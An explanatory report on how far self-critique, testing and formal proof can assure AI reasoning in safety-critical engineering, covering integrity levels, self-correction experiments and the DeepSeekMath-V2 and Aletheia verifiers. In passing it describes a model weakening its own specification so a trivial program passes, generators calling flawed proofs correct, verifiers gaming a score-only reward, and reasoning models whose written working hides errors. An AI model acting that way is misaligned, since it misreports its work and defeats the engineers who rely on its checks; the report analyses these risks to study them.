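# AI reasoning in safety-critical engineering: what proof checking and self-checking can guarantee

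## What a mistake costs, and the ways to check a piece of reasoning

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage, such as railway signalling, flight controls or the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers who build these systems have begun to give part of the work to large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code. The models write control programs, work through strength calculations, plan vehicle routes and draft documents explaining to regulators why a plant is safe. They do much of this well, but they also make mistakes that look exactly like correct work, so the value of their output depends heavily on how people check it.

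A model can reread its own answer and look for errors. An engineer can run the design in a simulator or on a test bench. For some kinds of work, a computer can verify a mathematical proof that the design meets its requirements. These checks differ in cost, and even more in what engineers can conclude from a pass.

### Hazards and integrity levels

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to an accident, such as two trains on one section of track. For each hazard, they define a safety function that prevents the accident or limits the harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might rupture in an overview of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The safety function is to open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar.

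That requirement specifies what the function does. The standard separately grades how rarely the function may fail, using four safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The valve in the example needs SIL 2. Each level has two sets of failure rates, one for functions that sit idle until something goes wrong and one for functions that work all the time. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the dividing line at one demand a year.

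| Level | Function that acts on rare demand: probability of failure per demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to claim the continuous rate at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million |
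| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 million |

HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action on about one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms and training, that rate may fall to one in a hundred.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion) or less, and no single failure may cause it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together was less than one accident in 10 million hours. The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from dividing that objective among the roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on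 a large aircraft. The limit is so low because fleets are large and fly for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, at that rate, a single critical system has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Why testing cannot reach these rates

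Suppose a control program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). Now suppose a tester has watched t hours go by with no failure and wants to claim that the rate is below λ. The clean run might have been luck. If the true rate were λ or worse, luck of that kind would have a probability of at most e^(−λt). The tester sets this equal to α, the risk of a wrong claim that he or she will tolerate, and solves for t:

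t = −ln(α) / λ

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is 4.6 billion hours, or roughly 525,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need more than 500 years. At 95% confidence, the total is still 3 billion hours.

The last column of the table applies the same formula at the strict end of each band. It follows an annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), the Indian printing of part 7 of IEC 61508. Under the annex, engineers can add up hours from several sites only if every site runs the same software version with a similar pattern of inputs and has an effective system for reporting failures. A bug fix creates a new version, so the count starts again.

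*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, when testing one copy of the system. Testing 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by considering an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t hours without failure, that observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure would therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but very little confidence in a billion.

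Fixing bugs during testing does not close the gap, because the bugs that cause frequent failures surface first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was about 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The program had become more reliable, but each further improvement required more testing than the last. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

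Having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output doesn't help much either, because the versions may not fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, then two of them fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the rate could be anything up to about 10⁻² per hour. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely.

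Testing can, however, be a practical way to show the required reliability for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly, though not for continuous control systems such as flight software. The standard's annex requires only 30,000 failure-free test cases to claim SIL 3 at 95% confidence for a function that acts on demand, provided the cases resemble real demands. Butler and Finelli found that a system with one input a day and a test time of a tenth of a second would need 1.32 years of testing to reach their target, compared with more than a million years for a system with ten inputs a second.

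According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", which is planned work to find errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. In practice, then, testing plays a supporting role, and confidence in the most critical software rests on arguments about the program and how people built it, of which a proof is the most exact kind.

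### What a proof establishes

A small program shows the parts. Suppose a controller sends a command to a cooling-water valve. The input x is the opening that some other part of the system requests, in per cent, and the output y is the opening that the valve receives. The program has one line:

```
if x > 100 then y := 100 else y := x
```

A specification is the exact statement of what a program must do. It usually has two halves. The precondition lists what the program may assume about its input, here x ≥ 0. The postcondition lists what must hold at the end, here 0 ≤ y ≤ 100. To show that the program meets this specification, one follows each branch and writes down what has to be true. These statements are the proof obligations, and there are two of them:

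- If x ≥ 0 and x > 100, then 0 ≤ 100 ≤ 100.
- If x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ x ≤ 100.

Both are plainly true, so the program meets its specification for every permitted x, including values that nobody will ever try. Real programs produce thousands of proof obligations, too many and too tedious for people to check reliably. A prover is a program that proves these obligations or checks proofs of them.

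Suppose a typing error turns the first 100 into 110. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A tester who tries 50 and 200 gets 50 and 100, both correct, and may well stop there. If x is a whole number between 0 and 65,535, only ten of the 65,536 inputs reveal the fault, so random testing would take several thousand tries on average to find one.

In model checking, a program searches every state that a finite model of the system can reach and reports any state that breaks the specification, usually with the steps that lead to it. Here it would go through the inputs and stop at 101. The method is automatic and its counterexamples are very useful to engineers, but the number of states tends to increase very rapidly as systems grow. A deductive proof covers all inputs at once, without checking them one by one. With the typing error, the second obligation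 becomes "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 110, then 0 ≤ x ≤ 100", which is false and therefore has no valid proof.

A proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification. The program `y := 0`, which keeps the valve shut whatever the request, also meets the specification, so a prover would accept it even though the plant would overheat. Adding a clause to the postcondition that y must equal x whenever x is at most 100 rules this program out. Even then, a proof does not show whether the request was sensible or whether the valve moves when it receives the command.

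In a British study of 34 incidents with industrial control systems, included in the IEC overview, the primary cause was the specification in 44% of incidents and design and implementation in 15%. A proof that a program matches its specification is aimed at the design and implementation errors. Writing requirements precisely can reveal gaps in them, but the prover cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of.

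Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to proofs as evidence. The first was that people and provers can both make errors in a proof, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, which they thought more fundamental, was that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. A proof's trusted base is everything it depends on but does not itself establish. For the valve program, this includes the prover, the compiler that turns the line of text into machine code, and the processor. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems yet.

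### Self-critique, tests and proofs compared

In self-critique, a language model reviews its own answer with no outside information. This takes little compute and can be applied to anything a model can write, including prose that a theorem prover can't check. But because the same model produces both the answer and the review, the two aren't independent. As with voting programs, an input hard enough to cause an error the first time may cause one again. Experiments are needed to find out how often self-critique helps.

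An external check is one whose verdict does not come from a language model, such as a simulation, test, measurement or prover. A test covers only the runs that somebody tried, and a simulation is only as good as its model of the world. A mechanical proof covers every input that the precondition allows, but only for the properties in the specification. Unlike a proof, a test on the real equipment can reveal a valve that sticks. Engineers often use an external check in a generate-and-check loop, in which a language model proposes a solution, the check accepts or rejects it, and the model repairs what failed.

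False acceptance, when a check passes a wrong result as right, is the error that matters most for safety. In the statistics that Butler and Finelli use, the chance of accepting a bad system is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is the producer's risk. An average score combines the two kinds of error. If 50 of 1,000 designs are dangerous, a checker that catches all 50 but rejects ten sound designs is right 99% of the time, and so is one that accepts every sound design but lets ten dangerous ones through. The first checker causes a few days of needless rework for some engineers. The second makes silent errors, which leave the work looking valid and raise no alarm. It sends ten dangerous designs into service, each with a certificate that discourages anyone from checking again.

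Loops make this worse because they give wrong answers many chances to pass. If a check accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a hundred wrong attempts. A sound prover doesn't have this problem, since a false obligation stays unprovable however often a model tries. Defects can still get through if the specification or the trusted base is flawed, as has happened in security software that AI agents wrote and a prover accepted. Railway and aviation authorities therefore have rules about which proofs and tools they will accept. If the model is also allowed to edit the specification, it can end the loop by weakening the requirement until something like `y := 0` satisfies it.

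## Experiments in which models correct their own answers

In the usual experiment on self-critique, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again with the review in its prompt. The researchers know the right answers, which the model never sees, so they can count how many errors the review fixes and how many it introduces.

### Early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, found that models gave worse answers after reviewing their own work. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems in arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the problems, so the first drop amounts to eight answers, but the three other models tested also lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice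 test whose wrong options often look relevant. The request for a review may have led the model to switch to one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop once they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% under that rule, but engineers cannot apply it to problems whose answers they don't already know.

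Reviewing also needs to be compared with other uses of the same computing time. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier study in which models successfully corrected their own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. It found that self-correction worked when models had reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into separate parts.

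### The arithmetic of a second pass

Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Of the right answers, a(1 − b) survive. The repairs add (1 − a)r. Accuracy after the review is therefore

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Suppose that a model reviewing its own answers repairs a fraction r = 0.30 of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction b = 0.02 of the right ones, so it is fifteen times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If 600 of 1,000 answers start out right, the model repairs 120 and spoils 12, and accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.708. If 950 start out right, it repairs 15 and spoils 19, and accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.946. Accuracy falls in the second case, even though r and b are the same, because there are far fewer wrong answers to repair and more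 right ones to spoil.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the change, (1 − a)r − ab, which is positive only when

a < r / (r + b)

With these rates, the break-even point is 0.9375. If r and b stay the same from round to round, each review moves the model's accuracy 32% of the remaining distance toward that point. Repeated reviews therefore improve a model that starts below 0.9375 and reduce the accuracy of one that starts above it.

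| Accuracy before review | Accuracy after, with r = 0.30 and b = 0.02 | Largest b that does no net harm, with r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.0003 |

The last row is closest to safety-critical work. A process that makes one error in a thousand would make about 21 in a thousand after this review. To avoid net harm, the model would have to spoil fewer than about three right answers in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the model to review about 10,000 right answers in a row without spoiling any, by the same statistics that apply to failure-free running.

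The formula gives equal weight to a repair and a spoiled answer. An engineer may consider the spoiled answer worse, since it puts a new, silent error into work that was sound. One way to avoid this is to let the review flag answers but not change them. A person or an external check then decides what to do, and b becomes a rate of false alarms, which take up somebody's time.

### Which tasks gain

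Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to calculate r and b. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026). Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (September 2026), using GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about what correlations imply about causes (Corr2Cause). The rates vary widely, as the table shows.

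| Study | Model and test | Right before | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 82.9% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
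| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% |
| Zhang | Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 21% | 1.4% | 87.6% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 88.2% |

Reviewing worked best on SAT puzzles, in which the model receives a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and has to find values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only means substituting them into each condition. A review removed about 66% of the errors on average across the five models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

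The other tests have no such simple check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some much easier to check than others. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each task's answers are to verify, and the ratings correlated with the gain from reviewing (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, from 11.0% to 13.5%, because so few of its first answers were right. In Codenames, a word game in which many clues are acceptable, the same model replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

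Some engineering answers, like SAT solutions, can be checked by substitution. An engineer can put a computed load back into the equilibrium equations and see whether the forces balance. A judgement about which hazards a plant presents can't be checked this way, so there is less reason to expect a model to improve it on a second reading.

Zhang found that always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Twenty of those losses were among the 28 models tested on BoolQ. The largest loss was on Corr2Cause, where a small coding model fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. The share of errors a model repairs is a poor guide on its own. In the table's BoolQ rows, Llama-3.1-70B repaired a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy because it also changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. All five instructions compared on BoolQ lowered average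 accuracy across 11 models, and the ones that pressed hardest for a change lowered it more.

A system could instead decide case by case whether to ask for a review. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For another model on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not always confirm that the training and test questions were separate. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models, which start from higher accuracy on tests like these and so have fewer errors for a review to correct.

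### Errors a model misses in its own text

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by keeping the question and the error the same and changing only where the error appeared. The wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, was either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued.

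Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

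Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot probably comes from the training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" rarely appear in the polished example answers used to train ordinary chat models, while a typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot fell by 76%.

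Every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer would not be penalized. The experiment therefore measures something like r but not b. The planted errors also differ from the ones models make. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that many, but about nine in ten errors remained uncorrected even when attributed to the user.

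A stronger model may have more trouble finding its remaining errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models on 500 harder arithmetic problems each. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model, made 30 errors and corrected 17% of them, or about five. The two weaker models made around 150 errors each and corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. Thirty errors is a small sample, but the pattern is discouraging for work that is already nearly always right. The break-even calculation assumed that r stays fixed as accuracy rises. If r falls, the case for a second pass is weaker.

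Having a different model check the output might help, because that model would be reviewing another model's errors instead of its own. Developers have also built separate checkers, such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained to find errors in proofs.

### What reasoning models catch

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer fairly directly. Reasoning models write out long working before answering, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards working that ends in a correct answer. These models often stop partway to check a step, and they catch some of their own errors. In Tsui's test, the blind spot of reasoning models was small or negative. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 57% of the errors in its own text, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, recovered from 91%.

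Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors near the start of a model's working, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. R1 solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems without a planted error and 89.3% with one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its score fell only about two points, from 91.9% to 90.0%. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 95.2% to 66.4% on GSM8K. Command R7B, a small model without reasoning training, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

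Models do not always show their corrections in their working. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the same two kinds of problem. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of them on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. Three models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on its output) openly corrected fewer than 6% on GSM8K. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer while leaving the error in their working. This makes it harder for an engineer to audit a calculation line by line, because the written steps no longer lead to the result.

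Natural errors were again much harder to correct than planted ones. When a model's working ended in a wrong result, the model seldom corrected it in its final answer. The highest correction rate was about one in nine, for the smallest distilled model on GSM8K.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning models gain from checking their own answers without outside intervention. They studied eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, identifying where each model first reached an answer and examining what it did afterwards. More than 90% of the later checks kept the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking made up 17% to 48% of the generated text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

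That gain is small but real, whereas in 2023 reviews mostly made answers worse. It also excludes errors that a model fixed before reaching its first answer, and much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may come from those earlier fixes. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on examples that contained more checking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all because the first answer was right more often.

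Asking a reasoning model to review its answer after it has finished has mixed results. In Zhang's study, one of the models distilled from R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, starting from 79.5%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started from 92.5%, corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, so its total of right answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216. At those rates, corrections and new errors would balance at a starting accuracy of about 91.5%, just below where the model started. About half of its first attempts hit a length limit, so the result may differ for a model with room to finish.

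### Right once and right every time

All these figures are averages over single attempts. An engineer who uses a model every day also needs to know whether it will be right again on a slightly different version of the same question. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. The best score on this stricter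 measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. The gap between the two scores is still informative, because each of the top five models could solve every family at least some of the time, but not consistently. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More thinking time may therefore be a poor safeguard for work that involves reading drawings or gauges.

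### Acting on exact feedback

An external check can show that a model's answer is wrong, but the model still has to use that information. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this ability separately by giving models perfect feedback. They asked 19 models for short texts that met strict rules, such as using an exact number of words and including certain phrases, or using a set number of sentences and avoiding certain words. A program checked each draft and listed every rule it still broke, including how many words to add or remove if the length was wrong. Each model had up to eight revisions.

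Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Other recent commercial models scored lower, with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 74.0% and Qwen3.7 Plus at 69.0%. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, reached only 56.0%. On the exact-length tasks, Llama beat three other small models by 42 to 77 points even when both sides started from the same text, so its lead over them was not due to better first drafts.

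Depending on the type of rule, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word, and runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts from the conversation, Llama became 42 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%.

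A loop that stalls like this wastes time but doesn't create a silent error, because the checking program still rejects the last draft, whereas a failed self-critique gives no such signal. The best models have almost no trouble using complete feedback on tasks this simple, but engineering tools seldom provide feedback that complete. A prover may report a failed proof obligation without showing which line of code to change or whether the mistake is in the specification.

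## DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to find errors in proofs

Most of the models in those experiments had no special training in reviewing their own work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this, using mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method step by step. The method is probably the strongest form of self-checking a developer has published.

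Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, but this works poorly for proofs. Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer, and many proofs have no final number to compare with a known result. Models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. A prover such as Lean would catch the flaws, but only after someone had translated the proof into a formal language. DeepSeek therefore trained a language model to check the proofs.

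### A verifier, and a check on the verifier

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward in training is

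R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by R_format, which is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could give a bad proof 0, list faults that do not exist and still earn the full amount. Anyone using such a report would look for the problem in the wrong place. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's report and judges whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its training data were reports that mathematicians had graded. The verifier's reward then became

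R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the grade that the meta-verifier gives the report. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this rise and had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from reports that suit this particular judge.

The meta-verifier mainly reduces false alarms. During training, R_score penalizes a verifier for overlooking a fault by comparing its score with the mathematicians' score. In use, there is no mathematicians' score to compare against, and the meta-verifier has nothing to confirm if a report lists no faults.

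### Rewarding a truthful self-assessment

DeepSeek next trained a generator, the model that writes the proofs, and used the verifier's scores as its reward. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made the reward depend on the assessment as well. The generator writes a proof Y and then its own fault report Z with a score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, which serves as R_Y, and the total reward is

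R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

The table works out the reward when the layout is right and the meta-verifier accepts the report in full.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports that its proof is wrong and 0 if it reports that the proof is correct. It receives the highest reward if it finds and fixes the faults in its proof before it finishes. However, the verifier determines what counts as a fault, so a wrong proof that the verifier scores as 1 also receives the full reward.

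As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. DeepSeek replaced their work with more automated checking. The verifier writes several separate reports on each new proof. Whenever a report lists a fault, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority result decides whether the fault counts as real. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

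In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels, which agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. But if a proof has a fault that every report misses, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept faults of that kind.

### Sixty-four checks per proof

The finished model writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing a report each time. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, preferably ones that listed faults, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

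Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, plus part of another, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both scores are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

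This is much better than models not trained to find errors do when they reread their answers. But the three contests contain only 20 fully solved problems, too few to show that the model rarely accepts wrong proofs. Even if no wrong proof had passed all 64 checks, the results would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 14% of accepted proofs being wrong.

### Aletheia and other research agents

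Google DeepMind applied a similar division of labour to research mathematics. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes an agent called Aletheia, in which a generator proposes a solution and a verifier examines it in ordinary language. The verifier can accept the solution, send it to a reviser for small repairs or have the generator start again. Aletheia can also report that it has found no solution, which saves researchers time. It scored just above 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), it also produced a research paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

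In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The verifier passed 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

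The verifier accepted a flawed answer on about 20% of the 700 problems, yet flawed answers made up 68.5% of the answers graded. The second figure is higher because correct answers to open problems are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers it receives are right, only about 2% of those it accepts are wrong. If 10% are right, 64% of those it accepts are wrong. A checker with a good record on routine work may therefore be unreliable on an unfamiliar design, even if it spots errors just as well.

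An improved Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. DeepMind ran two versions of the agent. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions answered the same six questions and returned no solution to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged the better answer to each of the six questions correct, though they split five to two on one. Picking the better answer required some expertise. Of the 12 answers, nine were right, one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the question. All 12 had passed Aletheia's verifier and a further review by a language model.

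Other groups built similar agents in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another confirms or rejects them, and Danus, in which a group of agents shares a growing network of verified facts. But a language model verifies the facts in Danus, as *Turing Agent* (2026) points out, so one wrongly accepted fact could undermine every later proof that relies on it.

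Language-model verifiers seem to have particular trouble with proofs that leave something out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between its own language-model verifier and GPT-5.4. Its verifier was wrong in 13, and in ten of those it had accepted a proof that lacked an important step.

### How far repeated checking can go

Suppose a share s of wrong proofs contains errors that the checker cannot see, however often it looks. It misses each of the other wrong proofs with probability m on every pass, and these misses are independent. After k passes, the invisible errors all remain, along with a fraction m^k of the others. The share of wrong proofs that get through is therefore

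s + (1 − s)m^k

With s = 0.05 and m = 0.3, one pass misses 33.5% of wrong proofs. Someone who measured only this first pass and assumed that all passes were independent would predict that k passes all miss a wrong proof with probability 0.335^k. The table compares this prediction with the miss rate calculated from s and m.

| Passes | Wrong proofs that get through | Prediction if all passes were independent |
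|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 5.0% | effectively zero |

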